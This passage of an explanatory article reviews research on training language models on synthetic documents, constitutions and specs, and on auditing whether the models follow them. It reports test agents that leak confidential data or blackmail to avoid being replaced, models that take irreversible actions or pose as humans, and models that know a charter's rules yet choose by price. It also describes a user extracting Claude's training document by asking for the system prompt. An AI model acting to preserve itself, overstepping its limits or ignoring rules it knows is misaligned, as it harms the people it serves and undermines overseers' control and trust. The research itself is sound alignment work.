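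That last task and the generality tests measure comprehension as well as acceptance. A model that repeats the 450°F claim but can't infer that it affects an oven's settings hasn't fully understood the claim. The failure of direct editing on these tests therefore suggests that the edits taught the model an answer without much of the related understanding.

A low generality score is ambiguous, though. A model that understands the cake claim and rejects it will set the oven to 350°F, and so will one that doesn't connect the claim to the request. The tester can distinguish them by adding a second version of the request: "Suppose the document is right about the temperature. What should the oven's setting be?" A model that answers 450°F to this version but uses 350°F otherwise has understood the claim and rejected it. If it answers 450°F to neither version, it more likely failed to understand the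 claim, or to recall it if the document is not in the prompt.

Robustness has even less to do with comprehension. The model had to understand the false law of gravity to pick it out in a text, but picking it out lowered the model's score on the belief test.

A model's belief in a document's claims doesn't show that it understood the document, either. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A model shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy easily recognised the warning. Training on the same documents still implanted the claims, and the warning weakened belief only in the egregious ones, which is consistent with what Mayne and colleagues later found with Negation Neglect. Slocum and colleagues had success when they instead trained the model on conversations in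 which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim.

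## Models trained on their own constitutions

Slocum and colleagues implanted claims about cakes and gravity, but developers also train models on documents about the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec each describe at length how the company wants its models to behave. A model that hasn't properly absorbed such a document may do harm, for instance by leaking a company's data. Researchers can also compare what a model says about the document with how the model behaves.

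In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays a crucial role in Claude's training, but that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they try to explain the rules they do set. One reason is that they think training Claude to follow a narrow rule could also affect how it sees itself. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, they think Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

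### The document that Claude recited

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 for its system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison recounted in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025) that the model sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that models often invent parts of their system prompts, but when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. The document he extracted was about 14,000 tokens long. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, Reddit users got snippets with identical wording.

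Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text came from a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were close to the original. Anthropic published the full constitution on 21 January 2026. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

The recitation was good evidence of memorisation by the usual standards for verbatim recall, because the text was long and not in the prompt. The ten matching responses would have been weaker evidence without Askell's confirmation, since a model can also repeat invented text consistently. Outsiders can't score the recitation exactly, because the published constitution is a later version. For example, Anthropic's position is described as not being "cognitive dissonance" in the recited text and as not being "a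 contradiction" in the published text. That difference may come from Anthropic's editing rather than a mistake in Claude's recall.

The recitation shows that Opus 4.5 had memorized much of the document's wording. Reciting the document, like reciting a software licence, is not evidence that the model understood it or acted on it.

### Learning the reasons before the examples

Developers usually teach a model to follow a constitution or spec by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document requires. These conversations demonstrate the behaviour but may be consistent with several different reasons for it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic document fine-tuning to add a stage between pretraining and this fine-tuning. In that stage, the model trains on varied, generated documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind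 it.

The first experiment used preferences about cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas the training had left out, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

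The model seems to have made an inference by combining two kinds of training text. The documents gave a reason for the behaviour shown in the conversations, and the model applied that reason to new subjects. A simpler explanation for the second copy is that documents that keep praising American things might make a model more pro-American even without the cheese conversations. Li and colleagues did test copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, and these showed the values less strongly.

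Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured the combined effect more strictly. If T is how often a model's answers show a value, then

combined effect = [T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 40 to 60 percent in a model that never sees the cheese conversations, and from 45 to 80 percent in one that does. The documents add 20 points in the first case and 35 in the second, so the combined effect is the difference, 15 points. The combined effect would be about zero if the documents merely made the model more patriotic, with or without the conversations.

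Baines and colleagues tested two values in six models. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could not be distinguished from zero. Their Llama model showed a combined effect of 16 points for the American value and none for affordability. In three models, copies trained on the pro-American documents gave more pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them, which is evidence that the documents alone had a strong influence. The replication was approximate because Li and colleagues had not released all their data and scoring code. Each result also came from a single training run. Still, some models seem to connect the reason with the behaviour, while others do so for only one of the two values or not at all.

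### Harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by taking a harmful action, such as leaking confidential data. In the spec for this test, they explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges with a user, with no email or tools.

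For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents. This follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method for teaching models to reason about a spec. Baines and colleagues later reran the test on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: original result | Qwen2.5-32B: repeated test | Qwen3-32B: original result | Qwen3-32B: repeated test |
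|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

(The figures are rates of harmful action.)

Li and colleagues conclude that neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result of combining them. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5. But for Qwen3, the conversations that included reasoning removed 40 of the 47 points that the combination removed, and the two methods differed by only 3 points in the repeated test.

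Training on the documents first also reduced the number of fine-tuning conversations a model needed. Qwen2.5 reached a similar rate of harmful actions with about a fortieth as many conversations, and Qwen3 did so with a tenth as many when the conversations included reasoning. But with enough of those conversations, Qwen3's rate fell close to zero with or without the documents, so we can't tell from this test whether the documents would still help a developer who does a great deal of fine-tuning.

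Askell and colleagues prefer rules that come with explanations, partly because they think a model learns better from them. Li and colleagues tested this by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

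Both additions lowered the rate of harmful actions. They differed more in how often the models twisted a safety rule into a justification for doing harm:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This failure resembles a misreading more than any other in these experiments, because the model cites the right rule but mistakes its purpose. A reader who knows why the rule exists is less likely to make that mistake. The result supports Askell and colleagues, but subrules helped too, so a developer has no reason to choose between explaining rules and adding subrules.

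### Knowing the constitution and applying it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe similar work on Claude at Anthropic. They say the main risk of training on documents is that a model memorises them without internalising them. It might recite the constitution perfectly but not reflect it in either its stated views or its actions.

Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on generated documents about the constitution, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. With a large set of documents that included many fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate in a test scenario fell from 65 to 19 percent. None of these documents targeted blackmail. Models that recalled facts about the constitution better gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat"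 internalised the content.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the drop in blackmail because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve recall and behaviour separately. Kutasov and colleagues also report that later reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the open-ended answers.

Turning the documents into questions and answers taught models facts less well than using the documents themselves. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents in pretraining, and that conversations mostly teach them how to use those facts. A model trained on answers about the constitution might learn only that assistants tend to make up such answers. The difference between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions.

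The example conversations also worked better when they included reasons. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to do something harmful in situations much like the test, and its rate of harmful actions fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in similar transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A small set of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma lowered the rate to about 1 percent, although the situations were much less like the test.

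Kutasov and colleagues asked some questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The gap remained when they added high-quality conversations in line with the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. A model can evidently learn an accurate description of a character called Claude without fully applying it to its own answers.

Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits they wanted it to have. Early models could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in real conversations. The researchers measured recall by asking abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and scoring how well the answers matched the list of traits. Training on documents raised this score much more than training on conversations did. After the team improved the documents, training on them also helped on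 most of the behavioural tests, though not all. Training on conversations that demonstrated the traits remained effective.

The timing of training on a constitution may also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person reflections based on a constitution and inserted them into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end. The first more often picked the one option in four that complied with the constitution. It also took the risky option 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. The second was at least as good at resisting attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests. The reflections demonstrate how to apply the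 constitution to a text, so this experiment doesn't show whether a description of the rules would have worked as well.

### The same knowledge, different choices

Baines and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a model can know a document without following it, or the reverse. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a Charter with seven clauses, none of which mentions price. For example, a crew must have enough skill for the voyage, and among qualified crews the one with the fewest voyages that year goes first.

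GLM-4.5-Air, a large open-weight model, was trained on tens of thousands of documents about clerks who follow the Charter. It was then fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples were consistent with both following the Charter and saving money. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time.

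The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, so that the clerk chose a cheaper crew instead of the one the Charter called for. The resulting model followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time.

The difference between the two models would not have shown up in their answers to questions about the Charter. They did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about its clauses, listed its criteria equally often when asked how they would pick a crew, and were about equally likely to say that following rules matters more than profit.

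The 164 examples were the only ones in which the two motives led to different choices, so they contained all the evidence in the fine-tuning about which motive to follow. The second model had learned what the Charter requires and also learned to assign crews by price.

A Gemma model that could reason before answering behaved similarly. After reinforcement learning on assignments consistent with both motives, it sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter word for word in its reasoning and still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model could no longer recall some of the rules or could recall them but did not follow them.

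Training on documents can still make a model less susceptible to bad examples. In a version of Li and colleagues' test with the email agent, Baines and colleagues replaced 2 percent of the good conversations with ones that violated the spec. Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 percent if it had trained on the documents, and reached 65 percent if it had not. When 20 percent of the conversations were bad, the model that had trained on the documents behaved as badly as one with no training on the spec.

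OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found little lasting benefit from training on documents about AI behavior. One copy of a model about the size of o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents, mostly fictional, about AIs making good choices, and another on documents about AIs making bad choices. The two copies gave different answers to multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. After reasoning training, they behaved much alike in most tests with realistic conversations, including a test of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, and in agentic tasks.

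These documents told stories rather than explaining a spec, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about constitutions. The later training also differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI's researchers deliberately left out safety training, while Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the benefit of documents lasted, used reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

### Auditing models against their documents

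The experiments above use models that researchers trained for the purpose, while audits test the models that companies release. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An auditing agent then pressures each model, in long conversations, to violate these statements. A second search looks for simpler failures, and a further step checks suspected violations against the document.

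| Document | Older model | Violation rate | Newer model | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o | 11.7% | GPT-5.2 | 3.6% |

The remaining failures included keeping up a human persona when a user asked whether the model was an AI, taking irreversible actions, and inventing precise figures. The audit can't show why the newer models improved. The companies may have trained them better on the documents or improved their training in general, or the models may have detected that they were being tested.

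A model could also do well on its own company's document because that document is easier to follow. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) controlled for this by testing each model on both documents and including three models from companies that wrote neither. It turned each rule into four tests, from a plain request to an adversarial one, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge the answers.

The three unrelated models scored 8.1 to 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec, with an average gap of 9.6 points. A Claude model therefore shows an advantage on its own document only if its gap is larger than that, and GPT-4o only if its gap is smaller.

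| Model | Points higher on Anthropic's constitution | Advantage on its own company's document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.4 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 12.1 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.3 | −2.7 |

None of the advantages in the last column was statistically distinguishable from zero. The study could easily have missed a small advantage, because it included only three unrelated models and their scores differed by more than 4 points.

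The models differed far more in how often they broke the strictest rules in their own documents. Haiku broke none of Anthropic's in 88 tests and Sonnet broke them in 3 of 87, while GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160, or 36 percent. Rhodes and Singer had two other models judge a sample of the answers. GPT-4o's rate in that sample was 35 percent according to the original judge and 22.5 and 42.5 percent according to the others, but the gap between GPT-4o and the Claude models remained with all three. The rates may be too high, because extracting a rule from a document often dropped its qualifications.

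### Why compliance is not a measure of understanding

Rhodes and Singer tested GPT-4o against the December 2025 edition of the Model Spec. The version they used was 16 months older than that edition and could not have trained on it, so its violations don't show that it misunderstood the document. They also tested GPT-5.5, which came out four months after the document. On a matched set of tests, GPT-5.5 broke 31.7 percent of the strictest rules, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o. Even those violations could mean that GPT-5.5 never learned the rules, misread them, failed to recall them, or knew them and did something else. The second Charter model knew its rules and did something else in most of its assignments, and its score on the quiz hardly changed.

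A model can also follow a document without knowing its contents. Many rules in these documents, such as those about honesty, describe what any well-trained assistant would do anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed OpenAI's Model Spec better than GPT-4o did, but this doesn't prove that it knew the document better.

The invented Charter allows a cleaner test because it could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Baines and colleagues trained one model on documents about the Charter and another on unrelated text. They then fine-tuned both on assignments that followed five of the Charter's seven clauses, even when this cost more. Both models learned to follow those five almost perfectly, so a compliance audit limited to them would have given both the same high score, even though only one had been trained on documents about the Charter.

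The model that had trained on the documents followed the other two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the model that had not. In a second family of models, the difference was smaller, at 37 percent with the training and 26 percent without it. Some of the documents contained worked examples of the two clauses, and training on the documents helped less when the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions.

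Fine-tuning a model on examples of only some of the rules in its training documents can make it follow the others less often. Baines and colleagues also trained models on documents about an invented programming language, "Python 4", and then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its rules. The models then followed those four rules more often but followed four other rules from the documents less often.

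A test of whether a model has absorbed its constitution should focus on situations that the document settles but the example conversations don't cover. When the model acts wrongly in one of them, the tester can ask the model what the document requires there, both without and with the document provided, to find out whether the model misread the rule, could not recall it, or knew it but did not apply it.
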